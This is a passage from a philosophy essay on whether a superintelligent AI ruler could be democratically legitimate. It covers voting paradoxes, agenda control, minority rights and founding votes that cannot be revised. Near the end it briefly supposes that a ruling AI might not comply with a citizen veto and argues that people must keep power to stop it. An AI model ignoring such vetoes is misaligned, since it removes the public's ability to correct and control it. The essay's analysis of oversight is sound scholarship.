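Abiri is concerned with descriptive legitimacy, people's belief that power is rightful. A relational egalitarian needs more than this belief, because people can sincerely accept a caste system. Abiri's procedures could still help make people equals, since a referendum that binds developers gives voters power whether or not it makes them trust AI.

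His proposal fits a single world ruler less well. Abiri criticizes Anthropic for addressing "humanity" rather than an identifiable political community, and a worldwide vote would have the same problem unless it helped create such a community. He also doubts that even a publicly controlled AI could take part in the shared judgment and public argument through which citizens come to accept laws. This doubt is weaker against an AI that can explain its laws and answer objections, though that would not make it a fellow citizen.

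### Himmelreich's case against democratizing AI

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, from its design to its use. He argues that the case for this is weak because AI works inside institutions that already have power. A welfare office that buys a fraud-detection program, for instance, may already answer to a parliament. New forms of participation would then duplicate existing democratic government.

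He also objects that participation takes time and money, which the most marginalized people lack, so better-off people may dominate the process. He calls the demand morally myopic and the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompt it. For example, a public vote on hiring software would not necessarily stop it from discriminating.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, reply that AI is not always a small part of an older institution. Social networks, for example, have wide effects only because of their algorithms. Existing laws also leave much undecided. If a law lets companies build generative AI only with watermarks, that does not mean citizens have decided that firms may replace their translators with it.

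Wielinga and Buijsman accept that participation can exploit people, and suggest paying participants and giving them power over how others use AI, rather than asking them to do design work for a company. But their main point is that people should have a voice even if it does not improve the results. They cite an experiment in which groups could discuss and change an algorithm's division of goods. Participants judged the process fairer, although 80 percent of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that the participants may just have learned that the division was already good.

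*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) describes eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions.

Himmelreich's point about duplication is fairly strong where parliaments and courts can control AI, but it does not apply to full AI rule, because the AI would have taken over much of what those institutions do. The burden of participation is harder to avoid, since a night-shift cleaner with two children, for example, has little time to compare draft constitutions.

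AI might reduce that burden. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andrew Hall suggests that AI delegates could follow politics for people and advise them how to vote. But he found that small changes in a proposal's wording could easily change an AI's voting recommendation. The companies also control the delegates. If the cleaner's delegate uses a model from the company that will train the ruling AI, the company could influence her vote before training begins.

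### Picking the winner by ordering the votes

Even if voters are well informed, whoever organizes the vote may be able to choose its result. Suppose three people must choose among three constitutions. A gives most weight to privacy, B to safety and C to economic growth.

- Ana ranks them A, B, C.
- Ben ranks them B, C, A.
- Cleo ranks them C, A, B.

Ana and Cleo prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. Each constitution therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one. The organizer holds a vote between two of them, and then a vote between the winner and the third.

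| First vote | Winner faces | Result if people vote by their rankings | Result if people plan ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| C against A | B | B | A |

If people simply vote by their rankings, the constitution that enters last wins. But voters who know the order can plan ahead. In the first row, Ana can see that A would lose to C, so she votes for B, which would beat C. This changes the result, but the organizer can still get any constitution she wants, as long as she knows the rankings and can tell how people will vote.

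Every vote here passes Kolodny's test, since each voter has a 1/2 chance of being decisive. But the organizer can influence the outcome without a vote, so a supporter of Equal Influence should apply the principle to the agenda as well as to the ballots.

Voting on the order would not help, because each order leads to a different constitution and people would disagree about the orders just as they disagree about the constitutions. Drawing the order by lot would solve the problem, since nobody would control the order. The problem doesn't always arise. If people disagree only about how to balance privacy against safety, for example, there will often be a compromise that beats every alternative.

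Choosing people by lot does not remove the power to decide which draft constitutions the public can vote on. Abiri's drafting group would have this power, as Harrington's senate did. If every draft lets the AI ban strikes, workers can vote as equals and still lose the right to strike. Letting the public add any draft that collects enough signatures would help, though rich campaigns can collect signatures more easily than poor ones.

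### From the winning text to the AI

Suppose voters choose a text that tells the AI to treat people fairly and keep them safe. Somebody still has to train the AI to follow it. The company's staff might write training examples about car insurance and have to decide whether it is fair to charge young drivers more, which the voters may never have thought about. A few employees could then have far more influence over insurance than any voter, even if they try to carry out the public's wishes.

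Outsiders could limit this power by publishing the examples, testing the finished AI and comparing it with one that a rival team trained on the same text. Voters could also approve or reject the tested AI itself, so they would not have to trust the company's interpretation of the text.

Vague values also leave a lot to the AI's judgment. Kolodny discusses a similar problem with human representatives, in which voters elect a woman because they trust her judgment, and she promises only to do whatever she thinks right. He allows that she might carry out the people's will by following her own judgment. A defender of AI rule could say that voters in Case 4 likewise chose to rely on the AI's judgment.

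But Kolodny considers the example highly unrealistic, because voters would presumably have some idea of what she favours and vote for her partly for that reason. People voting for an AI would probably do the same. A farmer who votes for a "fair" AI may expect it to let his daughter inherit the farm. If the AI abolishes inheritance because it thinks fairness requires this, he can reasonably deny that he voted for that.

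A longer text would leave less to interpretation, but fewer voters would read it. The text can also grow far too long. When Hall asked a group of AI agents to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they got almost nothing of substance done.

Abiri's court would better settle what the text means, since it could deal with cases the drafters did not foresee. But he expects it mainly to guide the training of new models, because constantly retraining old ones is impractical. If nobody can replace the ruling AI, the court could explain what the voters meant by fairness but could not make the AI apply that meaning.

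### Minorities that always lose

Equal votes can also leave the same people losing every time. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine repeated votes on white supremacy in which all 2,000,001 white voters support it and all 1,000,000 black voters oppose it. The black voters clearly have a complaint, but the voting rule passes Kolodny's test, which does not depend on how people are likely to vote.

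The political theorist Arash Abizadeh thinks each black voter does have less power, because people gain power when others are disposed to vote as they do. A white voter can expect to be in the majority whichever side he takes, because the social conditions that shape his opinions also shape those of other white voters.

Ingham and Kolodny reply that if one white voter changed his vote, the others would still vote for white supremacy and he would lose too. He would win only if whatever changed his mind had also changed theirs. They compare him to a man who prays for rain only on mornings when the newspaper forecasts it. Rain usually follows his prayers, but he has no power over the weather.

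Ingham and Kolodny also construct a case in which someone who usually loses has more power than someone who usually wins. Voter 1 always disagrees with voters 4 and 5. Voters 2 and 3 usually side with those two but sometimes join voter 1, who then wins three to two and casts a decisive vote. When voter 5 wins, he is one of four, so his side would have won without him. Using Abizadeh's own way of scoring votes, they calculate that voter 1 is more powerful than voter 5 if voters 2 and 3 join her more than 3 times in 23.

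If Ingham and Kolodny are right, the minority's complaint is not that its members have weaker votes. They suggest the complaint may instead be that the minority never gets what it wants, that the policies themselves are oppressive, or that the white majority has more power as a group.

The complaint about policies matters most for Case 4. Suppose most voters approve a constitution that makes the AI protect only their own religion from insult. Members of smaller religions had equal votes, but the constitution gives the majority greater unmerited regard. Equal influence over the AI's values therefore doesn't guarantee that people are equals under those values.

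Giving minorities extra votes would fail Kolodny's test and raise the question of which minorities deserve them. Ingham and Kolodny argue that Abizadeh's reasoning leads to an absurd result, because it would require compensating Bolsheviks for being unpopular. Wielinga and Buijsman instead want oppressed groups to have representatives whom decision-makers take seriously, and think majority voting is unlikely to be enough. Such representatives could help keep an unequal rule out of the draft. If the majority still insisted on the rule, the minority would need protected rights, which the majority might refuse to approve.

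### People who miss the founding vote

Even a perfect vote would leave many people out. Equal Influence covers everyone subject to a power, but in Case 4 more than two billion children would be subject to the AI without having voted, and well over 100 million babies would join them every year. Jefferson wanted laws to lapse after about nineteen years for much the same reason.

A one-time vote on the AI's values doesn't make the voters superior to everyone who missed it. Suppose a woman turned eighteen the day before the vote, and her brother was still seventeen. Her vote almost certainly made no difference, and she cannot vote again. Her brother can complain that he never had a say in how the AI governs him, but it would be odd for him to complain that his sister is above him. He would have a stronger complaint about being ranked below the older voters if they had favoured themselves, for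 instance by telling the AI to fund their pensions before his school.

Guardians could vote on behalf of children, and the organizers could appoint people to represent future generations, which might make the values fairer. But a girl whose guardian voted for her would still have had no influence of her own, and at forty she might disagree with all his choices.

The original voters also need to be able to vote again, because they may change their minds or find that the AI applies their values in ways they hate. Bistagnino (2025), in *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence*, reads Kolodny as saying that representative democracy can avoid relations of inferiority if citizens "retain sufficient control" over decisions. The voters in Case 4 gave up their control when they launched the AI. They are better off than Ingham's slave, who chooses from a list of masters, because they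 could influence their ruler's values and no person owns them. But like him, they cannot take back their choice.

On Kolodny's account of representation, representatives can carry out the programme on which people elected them, or do what they expect voters to want at the next election. An AI with fixed values can at best do the first, because it does not face another election.

Repeated votes would also make the organizer's power over the agenda less serious. *Complexities of Majority Voting* suggests that majority rule, often thought to divide society into permanent winners and losers, may be less of a problem because of the paradoxes of majority voting. In the three-constitution example, if C wins this year, Ana and Ben can replace it with B next year. With only one vote, the constitution the organizer favoured stays in force for good.

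Better procedures could therefore narrow the gaps in how people draft a text, vote on it and check the company's training, and they can give minorities more protection before the vote. But no founding procedure, however fair, can give influence to people who come later or let the original voters revise their choice. Both problems come from choosing the values only once, and people can solve them only by keeping some power over the AI.

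Citizens might not need to make the laws themselves. Kapelner imagines a system where officials chosen by lot make decisions and citizens have equal power to challenge them, for example through vetoes or judicial review. An AI could take the officials' place, and citizens could vote at any time to strike down one of its laws. People born after the AI's launch would get the same vote when they grew up. Kapelner thinks this would make citizens editors of the law, whereas people usually expect democracy to make them its authors.

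An equal say in editing the AI's values may be enough for someone who mainly wants to have no superiors. But if the AI did not comply with a veto, somebody would have to be able to stop it, and citizens would need equal influence over that person too.
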